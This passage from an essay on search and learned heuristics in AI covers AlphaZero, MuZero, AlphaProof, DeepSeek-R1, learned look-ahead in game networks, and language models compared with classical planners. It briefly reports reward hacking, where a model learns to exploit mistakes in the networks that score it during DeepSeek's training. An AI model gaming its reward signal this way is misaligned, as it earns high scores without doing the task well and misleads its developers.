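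| 5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.22 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.24 | B | +0.3 |

In the second row, for example, A has an average of 0.1 from one try and N(s) is 2, so its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.41 / 2 = 0.52. A's second try turns out badly, so its average falls to −0.1 and B's score overtakes it. C's low prior delays its first try but doesn't rule it out, because C's score keeps rising with √N(s) while it is untried. If A and B kept the same averages, C would get its first try at about the sixteenth simulation.

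After these six simulations AlphaZero would play B, which has the most visits. The visit counts also become training data. A received two of the six and B four, so the search recommends probabilities of 0.33, 0.67 and 0, and gradient descent moves the policy output from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards them. When the game ends, it also moves the value output towards the result. The error to reduce is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

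plus a small penalty on large weights. The result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, v is the value output, π(a) is the search's probability for a move and p(a) is the policy output's. If v was 0.3 and the player won, the first part is 0.49. The second part is 0.97 in this example, and would fall to 0.64 if the policy output matched the search exactly.

A better network improves the next search, which provides better training data. Samuel's program also learned from its own search, but it learned only how good positions were. AlphaZero learns which moves are worth considering as well, and it doesn't need a list of features.

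### What the match against Stockfish measured

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for all three games. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading alpha-beta program, after four hours of training. It took so little time because 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. A single chip would have needed more than two years. The full training run for chess lasted nine hours and produced 44 million games.

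DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. So AlphaZero is a general method, but each trained network is narrow.

In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. The 900-fold saving is the ratio of these two rates. It does not measure the difference in computing power, because AlphaZero ran on four chips designed for neural networks and each of its evaluations took far more arithmetic than Stockfish's weighted sum of features.

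Chess programmers also objected to the conditions. Stockfish had little memory for storing positions, and with a fixed minute per move it couldn't save time for difficult decisions. DeepMind answered much of this criticism in 2018 with a 1,000-game match under tournament time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search suited a neural network because it averages many of the network's estimates. Any network misjudges some positions badly, but averaging tends to cancel out the errors. Minimax instead passes the most extreme estimates up to the current position, so a single large error can decide the move.

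### Trading training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then varied the number of positions they could search per move from 1 to 512.

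On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computing power in training made up for a roughly fifteenfold cut in search during play. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would allow a cut of about 225-fold, though search can't be cut further once the program examines only one position. The exchange is less favorable than it looks because, as Jones points out, a search has to deal with only the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position it might meet. Extra training saves computation overall only if the program plays enough games for the savings in search to exceed the added training.

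Jones also found that each step up in board size required about seven times as much training compute to reach perfect play. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board with black, white and empty cells by 129 million. Training compute still grew exponentially, but far more slowly than the number of possible positions.

Between the extremes of random and perfect play, strength rose smoothly, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% in a match, and one rated 400 above about 91%. In Jones's experiments, a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games.

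Jones warned that this smoothness might be peculiar to Hex because its rules are simple. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers later found similar growth in Connect Four and Pentago, so the smoothness is less likely to be peculiar to Hex. But all three are board games with exact rules, in which a program can generate as many training games as the available computing power allows.

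### Chess without search

A program can also do nearly all of its search during training. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second judging each legal move. This produced 15 billion estimates, work that would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. The largest version had 270 million weights.

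To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies. On the website Lichess it reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly the same as AlphaZero with a search of 400 simulations. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

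The network did less well against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that volunteers built on AlphaZero's design.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy output only | none | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero, value output only | none beyond the next move | 1,992 |
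| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 |
| Leela, policy output only | none | 2,292 |
| Leela, value output only | none beyond the next move | 2,418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | none beyond the next move | 2,299 |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | a twentieth of a second per legal move | 2,711 |

Even a modest search added at least 440 Elo points to AlphaZero and Leela. The transformer finished 412 Elo points below the program it had learned from, so it would be expected to score about 9% in a match against that program. Making the transformer larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million weights to 136 million added 234 Elo points, but roughly doubling that to 270 million added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether still larger networks would close the gap.

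The program also used some search. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network rated many moves as certain wins and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. So when its five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99%, the researchers checked with Stockfish and played its choice.

Changes to the training method and architecture also made a difference. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had the network predict which of many narrow ranges the winning chance falls into, with partial credit for neighbouring ranges. This change let a transformer of the same size match AlphaZero's 400-simulation search on the puzzles. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, adapted the transformer to the chessboard, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted networks play better than theirs with less computation.

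### Which design wins in 2026

In 2020 Stockfish's developers kept alpha-beta search but replaced the evaluation with a small neural network, of a type that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi two years earlier. The network's first layer adds up a set of weights for each piece on its square. A move usually changes only one or two pieces, so the program subtracts the old weights and adds the new ones instead of recomputing the whole sum. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate many millions of positions per second on ordinary processors.

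According to Ruoss and colleagues, the network in Stockfish 16 learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. This moved human knowledge from the evaluation function into the training data. Stockfish's developers also trained later networks on positions from Leela's self-play games. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17 as using a hand-built evaluation supported by a network, but the developers had removed it in version 16.1, in 2024.

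This design leads in 2026. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists computer chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela as of 19 April. That month Stockfish also won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between chess programs. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, this was its twelfth title in a row.

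The final score was 59–41, according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Blass, 2026). Leela had lost the previous six finals, scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, and didn't qualify for this one. Reckless, which did qualify, also combines alpha-beta search with a small network, so both finalists had the same basic design.

Neural networks have replaced hand-built evaluation in top-level chess, as we would expect from step 3 of the argument from generality. But the best program uses a small network millions of times a second rather than a large one thousands of times, and its search still contains many rules that people wrote for chess. Chess suits this approach because a computer needs very little computation to work out the position after a move.

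### Do networks learn to search?

In all these programs, people wrote the search algorithm, but training might also produce one inside the network's weights. In Shah's noughts-and-crosses example, training first finds rules of thumb and later minimax.

In tic-tac-toe, minimax can get better results than rules of thumb such as taking the centre, completing a line and blocking a line. Suppose X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. None of those rules applies. If O takes a free corner, X has to block in the last corner, and the block gives X two lines to complete, only one of which O can stop. A program that plays out the continuations finds this and takes a side square instead, which leads to a draw. Training that rewards good results will therefore favour minimax over the rules of thumb, if minimax ever arises during training.

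Shah told AI Impacts in 2019 that the networks of the time seemed mostly to execute heuristics. But he gave a probability of about 70% that human-level AI would contain a learned search procedure if it came from roughly then-current techniques within two decades. Researchers have since looked for such a procedure inside game-playing networks.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's policy output with the external search switched off in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. They chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information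 about the rook move.

The researchers tested this by altering each puzzle slightly, for instance by adding a piece, and copying one square's activations from the altered puzzle into the original, in every layer in turn. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. In the tenth layer, copying that square's activations lowered the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect from an unrelated square was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

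They also found a component that often passes information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, badly damaged the network's choice in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the later move from the activations. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

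These results show that Leela's network uses information about a future move, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it also compares several lines of play, as a search would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that the network contains information about alternative lines and about positions up to seven moves ahead, though both varied greatly between positions.

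Looking ahead does not always determine the network's recommended move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output did not, along with 23,601 that the network solved. They found the signs of look-ahead in both groups.

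In the puzzles the network failed, the right move was usually forcing and often a sacrifice, and the late layers replaced it with a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to weaken this preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. In 97% of the failed puzzles, Leela's value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the chosen one. An external search one move deep would therefore have exposed most of these mistakes.

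Leela's policy output learns from the results of a tree search, so its training data already reflects looking ahead. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, provides a cleaner test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the puzzle only from rewards, without being given the rules, a simulator or a search procedure. The network has layers that it applies repeatedly, so it can work on a problem for several rounds before each action.

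Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, as in a two-way search, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first action, its plans became more accurate.

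To check that the plans affected behaviour, the researchers changed the activations to represent a longer route than the one the network would have taken. When they altered the planned path of the player's character, the network followed the longer route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer. When they altered the path of a box, the network did so in 56–81% of cases. Random changes of similar size had this effect about a third of the time or less.

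*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the mechanism in a similar network. Groups of activations called path channels hold the planned direction of movement at each square. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

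The researchers also used this understanding to help the network solve a larger puzzle. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

So gradient descent can find a search procedure as well as a heuristic, as Shah expected. However, the Sokoban network's design helped. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and each layer passes information between neighbouring squares, which suits a puzzle about moving one square at a time. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a few other networks and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a network without such a helpful design would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

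## Do learned heuristics work outside board games?

Learned heuristics have worked in video games, mathematics, programming and planning as well as in board games. In nearly every well-documented case, though, a program could score the results, at least during training. Some systems also rely on a search procedure that people wrote, while others produce a solution without any search program.

Board games are unusually easy to learn from. Their rules are exact, so a program can work out what any move leads to. A player chooses from a short list of legal moves, and nobody disputes who won. A program can also practise by playing millions of games against itself. Opening a restaurant is different in all these ways. Nobody can calculate how customers will respond to a menu, or list everything the owner might try. People may disagree for years about whether the restaurant is a success, and few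 owners open more than two or three.

Success at chess and Go is therefore weak evidence for step 3 of the argument from generality, the claim that the same recipe works in every domain. Problems that lack one or more of these advantages can help test that claim.

### MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero needs a simulator. When its search considers a knight move, code that people wrote for chess works out the new position. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that replaces this code with a neural network. It has three learned parts:

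1. The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as a board or the last 32 images on a screen, into a set of numbers called the internal state.
2. The dynamics function takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward, such as points scored.
3. The prediction function takes an internal state and produces move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

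To look three moves ahead, MuZero runs the representation function once and the dynamics function three times. The search is otherwise much like AlphaZero's. In training, MuZero starts from a point in a recorded game and runs the dynamics function through the next five actions the program took. Gradient descent then adjusts all three parts to bring the predicted rewards closer to the recorded rewards, the predicted values closer to the later results, and the predicted move probabilities closer to the moves the search recommended.

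The internal state doesn't have to resemble a board or a screen. Latplan's network had to store enough information to redraw each picture, but MuZero can leave out scenery that never affects the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also learned to play 57 Atari video games, where AlphaZero had no simulator to search with. MuZero's median score across these games was 2,041%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. It beat the best previous program, which used no search, in 42 of the 57 games.

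Search during play helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go. In Go, it kept improving as it searched for longer, up to ten seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, with no gains beyond about 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well using the policy output alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model is less accurate for Atari than for Go. Search helped more during training. When they replaced the search-based training with a standard method without search on Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

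MuZero learned the model, the policy and the value, but people supplied the tree search. The real game also supplied the legal moves in the current position, though not in imagined ones, and applied the true rules to every move MuZero actually made. MuZero trained on 20 billion frames per Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reused old games needed only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and reached a median human-normalized score of 731%. So MuZero can do without written rules, but it still needs a game it can play over and over.

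### AlphaProof searches for proofs

Like board games, mathematics has exact rules and clear outcomes, but it has no short list of possible moves. A proof may begin by introducing a quantity that does not appear in the problem, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, looks for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof starts with a goal, the statement to prove. Each step is a line of code called a tactic, such as an instruction to use induction on n. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns the goals that remain. Induction, for instance, replaces one goal with two: prove the statement for the first number, and prove that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

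AlphaProof's network generates a small sample of promising tactics, because it can't give a probability to every possible tactic as AlphaZero does for every legal move. A tree search like AlphaZero's then tries these tactics in Lean and samples more at positions it revisits often. The network also estimates how many tactics the rest of the proof will need, which is a learned version of the heuristic h in A\*.

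The network learned first from a large body of text and code, and then from about 300,000 steps in Lean proofs that people had written. Lean had far too few problems for training on AlphaZero's scale, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing, many of them in several ways. This produced about 80 million Lean statements. The main training loop then worked as follows:

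1. AlphaProof takes a statement and searches for a proof or a disproof.
2. Lean checks each step, so any proof that the search completes is correct.
3. Gradient descent makes the tactics in the completed proof more likely, and corrects the estimates of how many steps remained.
4. The improved network searches again and proves some statements that were previously too hard.

Mistakes in translation did little harm, because AlphaProof can still practise by proving or disproving a Lean statement that doesn't match the original problem. For very hard problems, the system repeated this training process while attempting the problem. It generated many variants, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trained on them until it could prove the original.

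DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants fully solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof also had easier conditions than the contestants, who work in two sessions of four and a half hours. It needed two to three days for some problems, and people had translated the problems by hand into the formal language Lean. DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

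AlphaProof's network learned which steps to try and how much of a proof remained. The tree search and the proof checker were conventional programs, and AlphaProof still used both when it solved the Olympiad problems.

### Language models learn to backtrack

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reasoning models are language models that write out long workings before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one.

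DeepSeek started with a large language model that had already learned to predict text. For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A simple program marked them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code on test cases. Each answer then received a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

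If four of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right answers a little more likely and those in the wrong answers a little less likely, within limits on how much the model may change at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model can't learn from them, so the method needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

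The reward depended only on the final answer and on a required format that separated the working from the answer. Even so, the model's working grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked earlier steps, tried alternative approaches, and wrote "wait" before redoing part of a solution. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%.

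This written reasoning resembles a search. The model works along one path and can backtrack by returning to an earlier equation. No separate program tracks the paths or decides which to extend, because the model learned to do this itself. When someone uses the model, no outside checker has to approve the answer, though during training DeepSeek supplied the questions and a program to mark the answers. The model also had a great advantage over AlphaZero, which started from random play, because the text it first learned from contained many worked solutions by people.

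DeepSeek also tried an explicit tree search modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The model divided its answers into smaller steps, and a value network guided a search through them. DeepSeek aimed to train both the model and the value network on the answers that the search found, then repeat the process. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this didn't work well. First, a language model selects from more than 100,000 tokens at every point, so the possibilities multiply far faster than in chess. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Second, the value network guided every step, so its errors damaged the whole solution, and it was hard to train a network to evaluate half-finished reasoning accurately. Search with a ready-made value network could still improve the model's answers, but DeepSeek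 couldn't reproduce the cycle of repeated improvement on which AlphaZero depends.

One team's failed attempt doesn't show that tree search is unsuited to language. Tree search did work for proofs in AlphaProof, probably in large part because Lean returns an exact list of what remains to be proved after each tactic. Half a page of English argument has no such summary.

Written reasoning soon worked at least as well on the Olympiad. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary mathematical English within the contestants' time limit. It scored 35 points, enough for gold, and an OpenAI model scored the same.

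All these tasks have answers that someone can mark reliably. DeepSeek also wanted its model to be helpful in general conversation, where no program can do the marking, so it trained other neural networks to predict which of two responses was better. These networks made mistakes that the model could learn to exploit, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used the networks only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Practice is less useful when there is no clear winner, because more of it may teach the model to get high scores from a faulty network.

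### Language models against classical planners

Language models can be compared directly on planning problems with the older programs from which the argument from generality starts. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022) introduced a widely used test. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, where a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The model reads the rules and a solved example in English, then writes a plan for a new problem. A conventional program checks whether the plan works. Of 600 such problems, OpenAI's InstructGPT solved 6.8%, and GPT-4, added in 2023, solved 34.3%.

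Even the successes might have come from familiarity with blocks. PlanBench therefore includes disguised problems, which replace the usual names with misleading words (such as "attack" for "pick up") or random strings. The disguise doesn't affect a classical planner, because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

Language models solved far fewer planning problems when the names in them were disguised. In the tests reported in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the best ordinary model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. Giving GPT-4 a dictionary from the disguised names to the real ones raised its score only to 10%. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names.

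o1-preview was still unreliable. On 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps, its score fell to 23.6% even with ordinary names. When the researchers made the goal impossible in 100 problems, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible and produced a full plan anyway for 54. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original problems, in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview took 40 seconds or more and cost about 42 cents per problem.

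Those results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems from eight domains, some with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. It compared the models with LAMA, which combines landmarks with h_FF, and with two winners from the 2023 planning competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each planner had half an hour per problem on a single processor core, while each language model had one attempt, without tools.

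| Program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved more of the ordinary problems than any of the planners, and with random names it came within three problems of the best planner. Its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from the structure of the rules. But recognising them explains little of its success, because random names reduced its score by seven problems in those four domains and by the same number in the other four.

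The results behind these totals vary widely between domains. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners to tighten the nuts on a gate at the far end. Each spanner works only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 of these problems and LAMA solved 15. A heuristic that ignores deletions (the facts an action makes false) is misleading here, because it treats a used spanner as still usable. One spanner then seems enough for every nut, so the heuristic doesn't guide the planner to collect the others before the worker has passed them. The classical planners remained well ahead in domains such as Rovers, where LAMA solved 34 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

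The language models produced their plans without classical search, and the checker only marked the finished plans. However, a planner's plans are always valid, and some planners can guarantee a shortest plan, which no language model can. Planners also need far fewer computing resources. They used at most 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a single disguised Blocksworld puzzle.

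Smaller models also seem to improve unevenly. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning helped with questions about single steps, such as whether an action is possible and what it changes. They helped little with questions about whether a goal is reachable, or which facts must become true in every plan. LAMA's code identifies such landmarks directly. The researchers also gave the models files for recording visited positions and dead ends, so they could imitate a search program. Eight models could use this set-up, and for seven of them it was no better overall than ordinary written reasoning. The strongest models might give different results.

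A language model can also hand the search over to a planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu et al., 2025) had models translate an English problem into PDDL, the standard planning language, correct the translation using error messages, and pass it to a classical planner. This raised GPT-5.4's success on disguised Blocksworld from 33.3% to 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% with or without the planner. The tests used only 50 problems per task, and a language model marked the answers. GPT-5.4's low score without the planner may also reflect how the researchers ran it, since the smaller and older GPT-5 mini did much better on the same group of tasks. In this setup, the language model writes the formal description, a job people used to do, and the classical planner supplies both the heuristic and the search.

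Learning doesn't always produce a better estimate than the older automatic methods. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the length of the shortest plan in domains it had never seen. They measured how well it ranked problems by difficulty, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The network scored 0.40, while h_add, which estimates the steps needed to reach each part of the goal separately and adds them up, scored 0.93 without any training. But the network had only 457 training problems from three domains, so the result mainly shows how badly such a method can do with little data.

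### Heuristics as programs

Language models can also write heuristics for a classical planner. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave a model the description of a domain, two example problems, and two heuristics that people had written for other domains. The model wrote 25 candidate heuristics in Python. The researchers ran a planner with each one on a set of training problems and kept the heuristic that solved the most.

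The planner then used this heuristic on new problems without calling the language model again. It used greedy best-first search, which resembles A\* but always picks the position with the smallest h, no matter how long the route to it is. A bad heuristic can slow the search but can't make it return an invalid plan, because the search applies only legal actions.

The heuristics that DeepSeek-R1 wrote are short and easy to read. For Blocksworld, each misplaced block adds 1 to the estimate, plus 2 for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block under two others adds 5. For Spanner, the program assigns a different spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough spanners. This corrects the mistake made by heuristics that ignore deletions, which treat a used spanner as if it could be used again.

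The planner solved 373 of the 720 test problems with DeepSeek-R1's heuristics and 243 with h_FF. In Spanner, it solved 70 of 90 with DeepSeek-R1's heuristic and 30 with h_FF. The test problems were much larger than the training ones, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. The best domain-independent heuristic in the much faster Fast Downward planner solved 324. Generating all the heuristics in the study cost about $7. But in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved four problems and h_FF solved ten. Older statistical methods, which learned a heuristic separately for each domain, solved 371 problems in total, almost as many as DeepSeek-R1's heuristics.

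Some problems are hard to express in the planning language. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a planner that accepts problems as ordinary program code instead. A language model again writes the heuristic once, and a conventional search uses it to find a plan.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extends this approach to many other kinds of program. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores candidate programs. Language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes. The evaluator scores the new versions, and AlphaEvolve keeps promising ones to show to the models later. This is a search through possible programs in which the models' knowledge of code makes useful changes more likely, while conventional software does the scoring and selection.

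One of the resulting programs is a heuristic. Google's data centres must choose a machine for each new job, and a poor choice can leave a machine with spare memory but no free processors. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that scores how well a job would fit each machine. According to DeepMind, the function recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. DeepMind chose it over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

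AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method, which dates from 1969, needs 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

The system works only on tasks for which someone can write an evaluator, and DeepMind names this as its main limitation. That excludes tasks whose results people can judge only through manual experiments.

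## Are neural networks more general than older statistical methods?

Neural networks are no more general than several older methods in what they can represent, or in what they could learn from unlimited data. Their main advantage is that they learn features, the aspects of the input that a prediction depends on, while most older methods need people to choose these beforehand. This matters a great deal for photographs and text. On tables of data, however, networks overtook the best older methods only in the past few years, and in a 2024 comparison of planning heuristics they did worse than simple regression.

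### What universal approximation leaves out

The usual evidence for the generality of neural networks is the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, and so did Kurt Hornik and two colleagues. It covers networks with a single layer of units between input and output, which calculate

g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the list of inputs, N is the number of units, and the a's, w's and b's are the weights. The function σ is a fixed S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. According to the theorem, for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error ε greater than zero, there is some N and some set of weights for which g(x) is within ε of f(x) everywhere in the region.

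An example with one input shows why. Suppose f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, and an error of about 0.05 is acceptable. A staircase with levels at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 stays within 0.05 of the curve if it steps up where the curve crosses 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. A network can copy this staircase almost exactly with ten units. Nine each supply one steep step, and the tenth sets the starting height.

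The theorem puts no limit on N. If someone divides the range of each input into ten parts and fits every combination separately, two inputs need 100 pieces and ten inputs need 10 billion. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find good weights from examples. The network's output can be anything outside the region.

### Older methods with similar guarantees

Polynomials are a better comparison for sceptics to make with neural networks than linear regression, which they often use, because a straight line can't follow a curve. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, and Marshall Stone later proved a much broader version that covers several inputs.

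Sergei Bernstein's 1912 proof that polynomials can approximate any continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1 uses coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability x. Toss it n times and apply f to the proportion of heads. The expected result is a polynomial in x of degree at most n. As n grows, the proportion of heads tends to be closer to x, so the polynomial approaches f(x). For the V-shaped function |x − 0.5|, the polynomial of degree 100 is wrong by at most 0.04, and the one of degree 10,000 by at most 0.004.

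A Gaussian-kernel method adds up bell-shaped bumps, one centred on each training example:

g(x) = α₁ exp(−‖x − x₁‖² / 2s²) + … + α_n exp(−‖x − x_n‖² / 2s²)

The width s is the same for every bump, and training sets the heights α. Ingo Steinwart proved in 2001 that sums of this kind can also approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that some kernel methods are more flexible than any neural network that would fit in a computer's memory.

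In 1977 Charles Stone proved that the nearest-neighbour method, which averages the outcomes of the k most similar cases, is universally consistent. This means that as the number of examples n grows, the method's expected error approaches the lowest that any method could achieve, whatever process generates the data, as long as k keeps growing while k/n shrinks to zero. Setting k to the square root of n meets both conditions. With 10,000 examples the method then averages 100 neighbours, or 1% of the data, and with a million examples it averages 1,000, or 0.1%.

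Universal approximation theorems show only that good weights exist, while Stone's theorem covers what k-nearest neighbors actually learns from data. Comparable results for neural networks usually assume that training finds the best weights. The theoretical case for generality is therefore stronger for k-nearest neighbors, one of the simplest methods in statistics, than for neural networks.

But Stone's theorem doesn't establish how many examples the method needs, and with many inputs the number can be impractically large. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. With two inputs, a square that holds 1% of the cases covers 10% of each input's range. With 100 inputs, a cube that holds 1% of the cases must cover about 95% of each range, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times is roughly 0.01, so the "nearest" cases are hardly near.

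### The most general method of all

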